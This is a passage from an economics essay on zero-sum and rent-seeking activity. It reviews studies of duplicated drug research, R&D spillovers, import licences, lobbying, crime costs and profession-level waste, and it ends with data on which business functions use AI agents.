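Drug companies often pursue the same idea at the same time. Joseph DiMasi and Cherie Paquette, in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development* (2004), studied classes of drugs that work in the same way. In the 1970s, the first drug in a class had the market to itself for a median of 10.2 years. By the late 1990s, the median was 1.2 years. In the classes created during the 1990s, the vast majority of later drugs were already in clinical trials when regulators approved the first.

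Companies were already racing to develop most of the later drugs before the first one succeeded, though critics often call these drugs copies. This makes the duplication harder to avoid, because nobody knew at the start which drug would work, and several attempts made it more likely that at least one would.

The later drugs are often useful too. About a third of those in DiMasi and Paquette's study received a priority rating from the US Food and Drug Administration, which is given to drugs that may significantly improve on existing treatments. Lipitor, the fifth statin to reach American patients, lowered cholesterol more than the earlier ones. Having several similar drugs also gives doctors an alternative when a patient reacts badly to one, and helps insurers bargain over prices. But the other two-thirds of the later drugs also went through expensive trials. The study doesn't estimate the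 value of the benefits or the cost of the trials, so it shows how common the overlap is but not how much money it wastes.

### Spillovers against business stealing

To compare the harm to rivals with the benefit to everyone who learns from the research, Bloom and colleagues distinguished the two groups by measuring two kinds of closeness between firms. Two firms are close in technology if they hold patents in the same fields, and close in the product market if they sell the same things. IBM and the chip maker Intel, for example, worked on similar technology but sold mostly different products, so each could learn from the other's research without losing many customers to it. IBM and Apple were close in both ways, because they worked on similar technology and both sold personal computers.

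For each firm, the researchers added up the research of all other firms twice, once weighted by closeness in technology and once by closeness in the product market. When firms with similar technology did more research, the firm's productivity, patents and stock market value tended to rise. When its product rivals did more, its market value fell, but it did not become less productive. Business stealing should produce this pattern, because a rival's better product takes a firm's customers without making its factories less efficient.

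The gains were much larger than the losses. An extra dollar of research earned the firm that paid for it about 21 percent a year, including what it took from rivals. The return to all firms together was about 55 percent, excluding what they took from each other. Neither figure accounts for knowledge going out of date.

These are returns on the last dollar spent, where contests usually look worst, as in junk bonds. Even so, each dollar a firm earns on that last dollar of research comes with more than a dollar for everyone else. In the longer data that Lucking and colleagues used, the ratio of social to private returns rose from about three to about four.

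Smaller firms generated lower social returns than larger ones because they tended to work in technical niches where few others could use what they learned. A niche firm with no rivals may do less for the rest of the economy than a large firm in a crowded field, since the firms that could learn from a firm's research are often the ones that would compete with it. Research is competitive and partly duplicated, but it is worth far more to society than to the firms that pay for it, so competition alone does not prove that the spending is wasteful.

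Charles Jones and John Williams used estimates like these to set a target for research spending in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1998). They took a social return of about 30 percent a year, which they considered a low estimate. In their model, doubling research spending halves the return, so a country should increase spending until research earns the same return as other investments. If other investments earn 7 percent, research spending should be about four times as high (30/7), and if they earn 14 percent, about twice as high. The often-quoted fourfold figure is therefore the top of a range and depends heavily on the assumed return on other investments.

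It also depends on the 30 percent figure, which comes from studies that compare research spending with later productivity. Firms and industries with good prospects may spend more on research and also grow faster for other reasons, which would make the return look too high. Bloom and colleagues address this problem by using tax changes and still find a large gap, but they study only firms listed in the United States.

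Duplication could also shrink the target. Jones and Williams modeled both spillovers and duplicated effort in *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2000). Firms in the model usually did too little research, and did too much only when duplication was strong and interest rates were high. Austan Goolsbee raised a more practical objection in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most research money pays salaries, and training more scientists takes years. Quadrupling the budget would therefore not quadruple research, at least in the short run, because much of any sudden increase in funding goes to higher pay for the same people.

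Diego Comin disagreed more fundamentally in *R&D: A Small Contribution to Productivity Growth* (2004). He reasoned that if research were as productive as the usual estimates imply, firms would already be doing much more of it because it would be so profitable. He estimated that research accounts for at most 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of yearly American productivity growth, and concluded that the country may already spend about the right amount on it. Comin infers the value of research from what firms are willing to pay for it, so his argument is weakest when most of the benefit goes to other firms, and Bloom and colleagues found that it does.

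## Lobbying and political spending

A firm that tries to win a government favour and fails usually gains nothing from the effort, whereas a laboratory that loses a race to a discovery may still have learned something. Suppose a country admits only 100,000 foreign bicycles a year and requires a licence to import each one. A bicycle costs $200 abroad, and the shortage raises its price at home to $300, so each licence is worth $100 and all of them together are worth $10 million a year. A tariff of $100 per bicycle would cut imports by the same amount, but the government would collect the $10 million. With licences, the money goes to whoever holds them, so importers will spend money to get licences.

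Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* describes how firms' spending to win import licences depends on how officials allocate them. If factories get licences for imported materials in proportion to their capacity, they build extra capacity and leave it idle. If wholesalers get them in proportion to their applications, too many small wholesalers set up in business. If officials decide case by case, firms travel to the capital, open offices there or hire officials' relatives. Most of this looks like ordinary business spending, and most of the people doing it don't think of themselves as competing for favours.

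### Counting the prize as the cost

Krueger couldn't observe how much people spent competing for import licences, so she used a model to infer it from the value of the licences. Suppose importing takes 100 workers, who could each earn $1,000 on a farm. Import restrictions raise the income from importing to $150,000, which is $50,000 more than those workers would earn by farming. More people then leave farming to seek licences, until 150 people share the $150,000 and average $1,000 each, the same as farmers. The country imports no more than before and loses the $50,000 of food that the extra 50 people would have grown, which equals the extra income from the restrictions.

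For Turkey in 1968, Krueger had prices for a sample of about a tenth of all imports. These goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and other charges, and they sold wholesale for 3,568 million. She allowed wholesalers a 50 percent markup for their normal costs, which left 1,404 million lira as the value of the licences. Imports were about 6 percent of national income, so licences for all imports were worth about 15 percent of national product. If wholesalers had needed a 100 percent markup, the licences would have been worth about 7.5 percent.

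Krueger's estimate for India in 1964 was 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of national income. Import licences made up 70 percent of this, and most of the rest came from controls on goods such as steel, cement and cars. A government committee had said that import licences were worth one to five times their face value, but she cautiously valued them at 75 percent of the value of imports. She left out licences to invest because she had no basis for valuing them.

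These figures measure the value of the prizes, which equals the waste only if people spent as much competing for the prizes as they were worth. Krueger made her conclusion conditional on such competition. If a minister always gives the licences to a cousin, nobody else applies, and the money is a transfer. She pointed out that giving one importer a monopoly could therefore leave a country richer than letting many compete, although a government that did so would be showing favouritism.

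*Rent Seeking in India* (Mohammad and Whalley, 1984) applied the same assumption to a wider set of controls, including those on capital and labour markets, and estimated a cost of 30 to 45 percent of national product for 1980–81. It is hard to believe that India used up resources worth that much in competing for favours, so the result is a reason to doubt the assumption.

Empirical studies also count against the assumption that competition uses up the whole prize. *Empirical Evidence on Rent-Seeking Costs* (del Rosal, 2019) reports that they found it uses up far less. In the lottery model, two equal rivals together use up half, which would reduce Krueger's figures to under 4 percent for India and about 7.5 percent for Turkey. The true fractions are unknown. Governments have little reason to collect data on favours they benefit from granting, so researchers have relied on indirect signs, such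 as whether capital cities have more expensive restaurants and golf courses (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016, *Where are the Rent Seekers?*).

Hillman and Ursprung expect competition for government favours to use up more of their value where a ruler or official grants them to individuals, as in many autocracies, than in rich democracies, where groups usually seek them. Krueger's assumption that competition uses up the whole value may therefore be more accurate for a country that relies heavily on import licences than for the United States today.

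### What Americans spend on politics

Bloomberg Government puts US lobbying spending at about $5.3 billion in 2025, based on the reports that federal lobbyists must file. Filings on trade rose 42 percent from 2024, and filings on tax rose 20 percent. Tariffs, like import licences, give firms a reason to lobby, since a firm can gain from an exemption for itself or a duty on its rivals.

Individual companies spend little on lobbying compared with their size. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

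Political advertisers spent more than $12 billion in the two years up to the November 2026 midterm elections, including state races. According to *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026), this was 8 percent more than in the 2024 cycle, which included a presidential election, and about three times as much as in 2018. WPP Media's advertising total excludes this money. House and Senate candidates had spent about $3.2 billion by late October, according to *How much are candidates spending for the 2026 midterm?* (USAFacts, 2026), but some of that paid for advertisements already counted in the $12 billion, so the two figures can't be added.

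Lobbying and political advertising together therefore cost about $11 billion a year, a little under 0.04 percent of American output.

An election is a contest for a fixed number of seats, whatever the donors want from it. Republicans and their allies spent $5.51 billion on advertisements in the 2026 cycle, and Democrats and theirs spent $5.11 billion. Advertisers spent $600 million on one Senate seat in Texas. If both parties and their allies had spent half as much overall, they might well have won about the same seats, although voters would have heard less about the candidates.

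### Tullock's question

In 1972, Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns then cost about $200 million, while government spending and regulation were worth hundreds of billions to the people they affected. If donors were buying policy, they were paying a tiny fraction of what it was worth.

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found the same gap three decades later. Defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government bought about $134 billion of goods and services from the industry. Crop producers and processors gave $3.3 million and received $22.1 billion in loans and price supports.

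Some of these comparisons exaggerate the prize. A defence contractor has to build the aircraft it is paid for, so the prize is only the profit above what it could earn elsewhere. If that profit is 5 percent of the contracts' value, the prize was $6.7 billion, still about 500 times the donations.

In 1985, the US House of Representatives voted 267 to 146 to keep a programme that held up sugar prices. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that without donations from sugar producers, the programme would have lost by 210 to 203. The donations came to $192,000, and the programme then moved about $1.1 billion a year from consumers to producers. Over five years, the industry received more than $26,000 for each dollar it donated.

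Returns like this are easy to misread, partly because people calculate them for campaigns that succeeded. Suppose 100 firms each spend $1 million seeking a tax break worth $100 million, and the spending raises each firm's chance of success from 2 to 3 percent. Three firms get the break, and each seems to have earned $100 for every dollar spent. But two of them would have got it anyway, and 97 firms got nothing. As a group, the firms spent $100 million to gain $100 million, so they made no profit from lobbying.

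The sugar estimate also depends on whether the donations changed the votes. Producers may have given to members who already supported them, for example because those members represented sugar-growing districts. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In about three out of four tests, donations had no significant effect or seemed to reduce support for the donor's side.

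They then ran their own test on the 0-to-100 voting scores that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce gave House members from 1978 to 1994. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate donors was associated with a change of at most 2 points, while a change in the member's party was associated with a change of more than 30. When they followed the same members over time, even the small association disappeared. Following members over time gives better evidence than a single vote because it removes each member's lasting opinions from the comparison.

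### Why donors and lobbyists don't spend more

The tax-break example gives one answer to Tullock's question, which is that spending can be tiny relative to the sums at stake when it hardly changes the odds. The firms were competing for $10 billion in total and spent $100 million, and spending more would have lost them money.

Lobbyists and donors may find it hard to change a policy's odds of passing because politicians can offer them little in return. Members of Congress want above all to be re-elected, so they can't stray far from their voters and their party. They can also raise money from ordinary supporters, which makes them less dependent on any one industry.

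Companies that want the same favour also leave the work to each other. Suppose 100 steelmakers would each gain $1 million from a tariff that would cost 100 carmakers $1 million each. If each industry acted as one, the prize would be worth $100 million to each side, and the lottery model predicts total spending of $50 million. If each firm decides alone, it compares the cost of its donation with its own $1 million and ignores the gains to the other 99. Total spending then falls to $500,000, a hundredth as much. The general rule, which Hillman and Ursprung set out, is that the two groups together spend

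v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are what the favour is worth to a single member of each group. The number of members makes no difference.

Trade associations can reduce free riding by giving larger benefits to members who contribute more. Free riding also can't explain why defence contractors give so little, since each contract goes to one firm, which has a strong incentive to spend its own money to win it.

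The totals miss some of the spending. A company that builds an unneeded factory to qualify for licences records it as an investment, and an executive's week in Washington may appear only as salary and travel. The $5.3 billion also covers mostly federal lobbying, so it leaves out much of what firms spend to influence state governments. The true total could be several times larger, but it would have to be far larger than that to approach the value of the policies at stake.

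Ansolabehere and colleagues instead think most campaign donors aren't trying to buy anything, but give because they care about the cause or because a friend asked, much as they give to charity. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, and about 21 million people gave an average of $115 each, too little to expect a subsidy in return. Even the 94 top executives the researchers studied gave only about 0.05 percent of their pay. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers report that campaign money had not grown appreciably as a share of output over more than a century, although government had grown a great deal.

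This explanation fits the 2026 elections less well. Political advertising tripled in eight years, much faster than people's incomes grew. Outside groups paid for 59 percent of the advertising on the Republican side ($3.25 billion), whereas independent spending was a minor part of campaigns in 2000. Rich people with strong opinions may still fund these groups, but the average donor of 2000 is no longer a good guide to where the money comes from.

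### Lobbying as information

Lobbying can also be useful, because lawmakers vote on far more subjects than they can study and companies often know the details best. For example, if a legislature plans to require a new safety seal on medicine bottles, a manufacturer's lobbyist might explain that the seal would jam most existing machines but a slightly different one would work. If lawmakers choose that seal instead, the manufacturer saves money and patients get the same protection.

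Lobbyists have no reason to volunteer facts that hurt their clients, so lawmakers learn most when opposing interests both lobby them. This is less likely when a policy costs a large number of people a little each. The sugar programme cost the average American about $4 a year, too little to make anyone hire a lobbyist.

The weak link between donations and votes doesn't show whether lobbyists mainly inform or mainly extract favours. Most studies looked at final votes, but a lobbyist can do more by changing a definition in a bill before the vote.

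### Costs beyond the spending

As a share of output, the $11 billion a year would be less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for combative advertising, even if all of it were positional. The larger cost probably comes from the policies themselves. Tullock thought that politicians in democracies can't openly hand money to a favoured group, so they choose indirect methods that voters won't notice. A city that wants to reward its bus drivers can't easily raise their pay above the going rate, but it can run extra buses on routes that hardly anyone uses. If the drivers gain $10 million and the empty buses cost another $30 million, taxpayers lose $40 million. The drivers would lobby only for their $10 million gain, so their lobbying would cost little however wasteful the buses were.

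Gary Becker argued that political competition limits this waste. Because taxes discourage work, taxpayers lose more than a dollar for each dollar they pay, while the favoured group often gains less than a dollar. Taxpayers therefore have more reason to fight, and the most wasteful policies should lose. But Toke Aidt later showed that this holds only if every group is organised and active. Bus passengers and sugar buyers mostly aren't, so Tullock's account is more convincing for favours whose cost is spread widely.

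Krueger also worried that if people come to believe the rich got their money through connections, they may ask the government to intervene more, and that each new control creates more favours to compete for.

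## Estimates for the whole economy, and why they differ so much

Economists have also tried to add up every contest in the United States. Their totals run from less than 2 percent of income to about a quarter of national product, and a related measure reaches more than half. The totals differ because the studies count different things, rather than because the economy changed that much between them, so a total means little unless the reader knows what it includes.

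### The cost of making exchanges

The largest figure is for the transaction sector. Wallis and North (1986), in *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970*, define it as the resources people use to make exchanges rather than to make things. When a family buys a house, its transaction costs are whatever it spends that the seller doesn't receive, such as a lawyer's fee and the weekends spent looking at other houses. The seller has transaction costs too, such as the agent's commission. Wallis and North could measure only what people paid for, so their figure includes the lawyer's fee and the agent's commission but not the weekends.

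The estimate includes everything that shops, wholesalers, banks, insurers and estate agents used, plus the pay of people in other industries who mainly buy, sell, supervise or keep records. In 1970, trade came to 18 percent of national product, finance, insurance and real estate to 12 percent, and the pay of such workers in other private industries to 10 percent. Government, mostly defence, added 14 percent, or 6 percent on a narrower definition. The total was between 47 and 55 percent of national product in 1970, up from about a quarter in 1870.

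Wallis and North's total is not an estimate of zero-sum activity. They write that none of the services it counts is unproductive, because the people who make an exchange end up better off even after paying for those services. But the total does include some contests. In one of their examples, an owner paints a house to make its true condition harder to see. The paint raises the price, the buyer spends more on checking the building, and society is poorer. The total counts the inspector who checks that house in the same way as one who finds a gas leak.

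Wallis and North were also unsure whether to count locks as transaction costs. They imagine a castaway who fits a lock to keep a clever monkey out of the house. The lock protects property, but nobody has exchanged anything. If the house is in Manhattan and the intruder is a man, they admit they don't know whether the lock is a transaction cost. They included police and guards because they felt uncomfortable leaving them out.

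### Spending to take and spending to keep

In *An Estimate of Resource Expenditures on Transfer Activity in the United States*, Laband and Sophocleus (1992) added up what Americans spent in 1985 to bring about or prevent transfers that were neither exchanges nor charity. They deliberately counted locks and alarms as well as burglars' tools. The total was nearly $1 trillion, about a quarter of that year's national product of just over $4 trillion. They added that national product includes many of these costs, which arguably don't belong there. Excluding them from national product would raise the share to nearer a third.

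When Laband and Sophocleus published their first estimates in *The social cost of rent-seeking* (1988), the journal's editor added a note saying that the method had obvious weaknesses but that he could not think of a better one, and inviting readers to improve on it.

David Laband and George McClintock did a similar count for 1997 in their book *The Transfer Society*. According to FEE's *The Transfer Society* (2002), a favourable review, they treat spending to define property rights as useful and spending to take or defend property whose ownership is already clear as waste. Their total was $549 billion, of which $424 billion went on direct transfers such as theft and $125 billion on transfers arranged through government.

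That is about 6 percent of American output in 1997. If the two counts were comparable, transfer activity would have fallen by almost half in dollars while the economy doubled. This is not believable, so the counts must differ a great deal in what they include or how they value it.

The economist Edgar Browning criticised the 1997 list in a review for the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank. Five items make up nearly three-quarters of the total: $154 billion for national defence, $92 billion for injury lawsuits, $72 billion for private security, $51 billion for tax paperwork and $33 billion for police. Locks cost about $6 billion. Lobbying, the item closest to what Tullock had in mind, cost $7.5 billion.

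Browning objects that few economists would call defence and police a waste, and that they probably do more good, compared with having none, than anything else governments do. It is also cheaper for householders to lock their doors than for police officers to guard every home around the clock. He accepts that tax paperwork is a real loss, but says he and his accountant do it to obey the law, not to avoid taxes.

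If we follow Browning and remove defence, police and private security, $290 billion is left. Removing tax paperwork as well leaves $239 billion, or 2.8 percent of output. That total includes $92 billion for lawsuits. If the lawsuit figure counts compensation as well as legal costs, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's figures do, part of it is a transfer and the total should be lower.

### Crime and security

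Estimates for crime are even larger. *The Aggregate Cost of Crime in the United States* (Anderson, 2021) puts the annual cost at $4.71 trillion to $5.76 trillion. About $1.85 trillion of this is a transfer of property from victims to criminals, so the net cost is $2.86 trillion to $3.92 trillion, or roughly 13 to 18 percent of American output shortly before publication.

Anderson's earlier study, *The Cost of Crime* (2011), reached a net total of $1.7 trillion. It defines the cost of crime as everything that would not exist if everybody obeyed the law, which includes locks and the time spent using them. Locks are a minor item if only the hardware is counted, but the time makes them one of the largest. Anderson values the time Americans spend locking and unlocking doors at $164 billion a year, more than the $113 billion they spend on police. That is about $700 per adult, or nearly six minutes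 a day at $20 an hour, which seems high.

Most of the dollar value in these totals is not spending. Miller, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Incidence and Costs of Personal and Property Crimes in the United States*, estimate that such crimes cost between $2.2 trillion and $3.0 trillion in 2017, of which $1.95 trillion is the victims' lost quality of life. The pain an assault causes is a real harm, but it is not bought or sold and is not part of national output. Describing the cost of crime as a share of economic activity therefore compares a total that is mostly lost quality of life with a measure of output.

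Actual spending is much smaller. American state and local governments spent $274 billion on police, courts and prisons in 2021, and the federal government spends about $58 billion a year, according to the Economic Strategy Group (2024). Together that is about 1.4 percent of output. The same paper quotes Anderson's larger range and says it excludes indirect costs, although Anderson lists fear, private protection and lost time among the things it includes. British estimates depend just as much on what they include. *The Costs of Crime* (2025), from the think tank Policy Exchange, puts the tangible costs at 6.5 percent of output, and the total at 10 percent once it includes the ways people change their behaviour out of fear.

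Some security spending only shifts crime from one potential victim to another. Grove City, Pennsylvania, added $678,394 to its police budget in 2010. Anderson considers what would happen if the extra officers only drove the same crimes to nearby Harrisville. Recorded crime in Grove City would fall, but the area as a whole would have as much crime as before and would have spent more on police. If the officers instead let residents spend $1 million less on their own protection, with no change in crime, people would be better off overall. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and none of the national totals separates protection that prevents crime from protection that moves it elsewhere.

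### Profession by profession

The 2005 figures from Lockwood and colleagues count the good that each profession does to others as well as the harm.

| Profession | Share of all income earned | Effect on others, as a share of all income | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.3% | −1.4% | Extra cost of active investing |
| Law | 2.1% | −0.2% | Comparison of countries' growth |
| Management | 12.9% | 0, or −7.7% | Rival accounts of executive pay |
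| Engineering | 3.9% | +0.6% | Comparison of countries' growth |
| Teaching | 3.2% | +7.3% | Effect of schooling on earnings |
| Research | 1.8% | +16.7% | Value of longer lives |
| Consulting and IT | 3.6% | 0 | Experiment with consultants |
| Sales | 3.3% | 0 | No estimate |
| Medicine | 2.9% | 0 | No estimate |
| Arts and sport | 1.4% | 0 | No estimate |
| Real estate | 1.0% | 0 | No estimate |
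| All other work | 59.7% | 0 | No estimate |

The finance figure is French's $90.7 billion for 2005, divided by $6.3 trillion of income. Lockwood and colleagues treated all $90.7 billion as a loss because they believed that share prices had become no better at predicting earnings since 1960. The published study of those prices found an improvement, so some of the spending had a benefit. The figure also leaves out bonds, currencies and the races between fast traders, which would raise the estimate.

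The estimate for managers depends on what explains executive pay. Some economists think it reflects skill and the size of the firm, which implies no harm to others. Others estimate that 60 percent of the response of chief executives' pay to tax rates comes from bargaining for a larger share of the firm's income. The figure of −7.7 applies that 60 percent to the earnings of all managers. This is a large extrapolation from chief executives, since the category also includes people who run canteens and funeral homes. Lockwood and colleagues use zero in their main estimate for much the same reason.

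The estimates in the positive rows are no more certain. The research figure comes from a study that valued the extra years of life from medical research at 20 percent of national output a year. Lockwood and colleagues added that benefit to output and calculated its share of the total, which is 0.2/1.2, or 16.7 percent. A narrower method, based on the patents that follow from university research, gives 2.7 percent. The teaching figure is calculated by assuming that a year of school raises pay by 10.5 percent because it makes people more productive, then subtracting teachers' own earnings. If part of the higher pay comes from moving ahead of other applicants, the benefit to society is smaller.

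The negative rows add up to 1.6 percent, or 9.3 percent with the more negative figure for managers. The positive rows add up to 24.6 percent, so on the main figures skilled work does outsiders far more good than harm. But with the more negative figure for managers and the lower one for research, gains of 10.6 percent only slightly exceed losses of 9.3 percent.

More than two-thirds of all income is in rows set to zero for lack of an estimate. Two of those zeros are almost certainly wrong. If between a quarter and a half of real estate income is waste, as the studies of estate agents suggest, that row should be about −0.3 to −0.5. If salespeople take customers from rivals to the same extent as advertising does, and do nothing else for outsiders, the sales row should be about −1.2 to −2.5. These changes raise the negative total from 1.6 percent to between 3 and 4.6 percent, with the figure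 for managers unchanged. The new figures are rough, because the real estate row includes property managers and the sales row includes people who explain complicated machinery to engineers.

### The regression behind the figure for lawyers

The figure for law comes from a 1991 study by Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, which tested whether countries grow more slowly when talented people go into rent-seeking. They could not observe rent-seeking, so they used the share of college students studying law as a stand-in for it, and the share studying engineering as a stand-in for enterprise. They compared these shares with countries' growth between 1970 and 1985.

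In the version that Lockwood and colleagues used, each extra percentage point of students in law is associated with growth 0.078 percentage points lower. Law students were 2.4 percent of American students, and 2.4 × 0.078 is about 0.19, rounded to 0.2 in the table. The engineering figure is calculated the same way from the same regression, as 10.7 × 0.054.

The link between law enrolment and slow growth is fragile. It was not statistically significant across all 91 countries in the study. It became significant only among the 55 countries with more than 10,000 college students, and only after adjusting for investment, schooling, government spending and political upheaval. Other differences between countries may also explain it. Where the best careers are in government and a law degree is the usual way in, many students will study law, and growth may be slow because of the government rather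 than the lawyers.

Lockwood and colleagues take two more steps to turn the regression into a cost. The regression describes growth, so a loss of 0.19 percent a year would compound to about 2.8 percent of output after 15 years. They count the loss only once, to be conservative, so the figure for law could be many times larger if the regression is right. They also multiply by the full 2.4 points, which compares the United States with a country that has no law students, where contracts would be hard to write and harder to enforce. New Jersey's pay disputes make the sign of the figure plausible, but its size is close to a guess.

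### Rents are the prize, not the spending

Estimates of rents, the profits a firm earns beyond what competition would allow, look like another measure of zero-sum activity. In *The Scale and Policy Implications of Nonfinancial Business Rents*, a working paper from the Political Economy Research Institute, Jarsulic (2025) estimates that American nonfinancial corporations earned $1.4 trillion in rents in 2023, or 10 percent of the value they added.

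Suppose a company's buildings, machines and software would cost $100 million to replace, but its shares and debt are worth $260 million. If anyone could enter the business, a rival would spend $100 million to build something worth $260 million, and new entrants would keep coming until the gap closed. If the gap persists, Jarsulic treats it as the value of rents, here $160 million, or 62 percent of what the company is worth. The example's ratio of market value to replacement cost, 2.6, is the actual average for nonfinancial corporations in 2023, up from 1.4 in the 1960s.

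A second method compares profits with capital across 55 industries and gives $1.7 trillion for all nonfinancial business, including partnerships and sole owners. That total includes the corporations in the first estimate, so the two figures can't be added. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods count as rent whatever the official measure of capital doesn't explain. If that measure leaves out assets such as a trusted brand or a well-run organisation, both estimates will be too high. The first estimate will also rise whenever investors become more optimistic.

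Even a perfect measure of rents would not show how much firms spend to get them. A drug company that holds a patent collects the rent every year without competing for it again. Counting the whole $1.7 trillion as waste would repeat the assumption behind Krueger's figure for Turkey, that rivals spend as much as the prize is worth. In the lottery model, two equal rivals would together spend half the value of the prize, which here is about 3 percent of output. Nobody has the records to check how much firms actually spend, since the spending is spread among patent lawyers, acquisitions, advertising and lobbying.

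### Management jobs and useless jobs

In *The Zero-Sum Economy* (Project Syndicate, 2018), Adair Turner, a former chair of Britain's financial regulator, names two categories of work that he thinks are likely to contain a lot of zero-sum activity. Management and administration made up 17.6 percent of American jobs and 30 percent of pay. Financial and business services had grown over 20 years from 15 to 18 percent of jobs and from 20 to 24 percent of output. Turner doesn't say how much of this work is zero-sum, and he warns that measuring it is inherently difficult.

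The two categories overlap, since a bank's managers are in both, and both are very broad. Turner's management category has more than four times as many workers as the one Lockwood and colleagues used, which was 3.9 percent of the workforce. Turner's includes both a clerk who makes sure a hospital doesn't run out of blood and an executive who spends the year on tax avoidance. The figures are best read as showing where there could be zero-sum work.

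The anthropologist David Graeber made a bolder claim, that as much as 30 percent of all work is in pointless jobs that arise from competition for income and status. Whether surveys of workers support this depends on the question asked. In a 2015 YouGov poll, 37 percent of workers in Britain thought their job made no meaningful contribution to the world. But *Socially Useless Jobs* (2019), by Robert Dur and Max van Lent, found that only about 8 percent of roughly 100,000 workers in 47 countries considered their job useless to society, and another 17 percent were unsure. Many people who would hesitate to say that they contribute to the world, such as photocopier repairers, would still call their work useful.

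Neither survey measures zero-sum work, because workers can't easily recognize it. Turner describes a gifted fundraiser who wins a larger share of donations for a charity. The fundraiser has good reason to feel useful, even if all the money would otherwise have gone to another charity with an equally devoted fundraiser. A clerk who files reports that nobody reads may rightly feel useless, but that job is wasteful rather than zero-sum, because it takes nothing from anyone.

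### Reconciling the totals

All of these figures are for the United States, and no two of them count the same thing.

| Estimate | Year | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallis and North | 1970 | Cost of making exchanges, including useful ones | 47–55% of national product |
| Laband and Sophocleus | 1985 | Spending to force or prevent transfers | About 25% of national product |
| Anderson | Published 2021 | Harm from crime and the cost of preventing it, net of transfers | About 13–18% of output |
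| Laband and McClintock | 1997 | Spending to force or prevent transfers | 6.4% of output |
| The same, without defence, police, private security and tax paperwork | 1997 | Lawsuits, lobbying and smaller items | 2.8% of output |
| Jarsulic | 2023 | Rents, whatever firms spent to get them | About 6% of output |
| Lockwood and colleagues, managers harmless | 2005 | Net loss that finance and law cause to others | 1.6% of income |
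| Lockwood and colleagues, managers harmful | 2005 | The same, plus management | 9.3% of income |

Protection accounts for a large part of the gap between 25 and 1.6 percent. In the 1997 list, where the items are known, defence, police and private security make up almost half of the total. Whether they belong in the list depends on what the spending is compared with. All of it is waste compared with a world in which nobody steals or invades, but nearly all of it is worth buying for a household or country that would otherwise be the only one without protection. A government usually needs to know what the last billion dollars adds, which none of the totals measure.

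Another part of the difference comes from whether an estimate is gross or net. People in finance and law earned 6.4 percent of income in 2005, but the table lists a net loss of 1.6 percent from their work, because most of what they do is worth paying for. A gross count would be four times as large. Estimates also depend on the total they are divided by. Lockwood and colleagues divide by $6.3 trillion of earned income, while output that year was about $13 trillion, so their 1.6 percent is only 0.8 percent of output.

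The estimates can't be added because they overlap. Wallis and North count a department store guard as part of the trade sector, Laband and McClintock as private security, and Anderson as a cost of crime. Injury lawyers appear in both the 1997 list and the law row of the occupational table.

These estimates also leave out the waste in spending meant to keep up with other people. A car bought to match the neighbours' counts as an ordinary purchase, so the people who built it are in the row for all other work, with an effect of zero. Household spending is about two-thirds of American output. The survey evidence on status roughly suggests that households would spend 10 to 15 percent less if they all cut back together. That would be 7 to 10 percent of output, more than everything left in the 1997 list after removing protection and tax paperwork. This evidence is thinner than the evidence on lawyers'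 fees or fund charges, but leaving this waste out amounts to assuming that it is zero.

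## Which business functions are buying AI agents, and how positional they are

AI agents do a very different mix of work from the economy as a whole, so we can't simply apply a national estimate of zero-sum activity to them. Computer and mathematical jobs account for 1.8 percent of the world's workers, but tasks from those jobs make up about half of what companies do with Anthropic's models through its API, the service for building them into other products (Stein 2026, *How are AI agents used?*).

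A better estimate starts from the agents' own work. Take each business function's share of agent use, multiply it by that function's positional share, and add up the results:

P = sum of (function's share of agent use × its positional share)

If agents did 60 percent of their work in bookkeeping, where nobody loses, and 40 percent in advertising that was half positional, P would be 20 percent. AI companies have measured how agent use is divided among business functions, but nobody has measured how much of that use is positional. The positional shares are therefore judgments, and the evidence from each sector only limits how high or low they can reasonably go.

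### Counting firms, agents or activity

More firms use AI in sales and marketing than in any other business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a US Census Bureau survey to estimate that 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those firms, 52 percent used it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in IT. The survey covers every kind of AI, so a firm that asks a chatbot for a slogan counts the same as one whose agents run its campaigns. Only about 10 percent of the businesses surveyed responded.

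The leading areas have similar numbers of agents in operation. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed the people behind 69 deployed agents and found that 48 percent of the agents were used in technology, 44 percent in finance and banking and 42 percent in corporate services, with some used in more than one area. An agent with a few hundred users counts as much in these percentages as one with a million.

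Software is far ahead of other business functions in agent activity. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on the company's API. Software engineering made up 49.7 percent of them. The next largest function was back-office automation at 9.1 percent, according to the software vendor Cosmic, which copied the values from Anthropic's chart.

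A business function can have most of a company's agent users but little of its agent activity. Suppose a company has nine salespeople, each with an agent that files one report a day, and one programmer whose agent takes 300 actions a day. Sales has 90 percent of the users, and programming has 97 percent of the activity. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among OpenAI's business customers. It compared use of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work, by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes. Codex produced 26.8 percent of the average engineer's tokens but 88.3 percent of all engineers' tokens, because the engineers who use it use it heavily. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9 and 17.6 percent.

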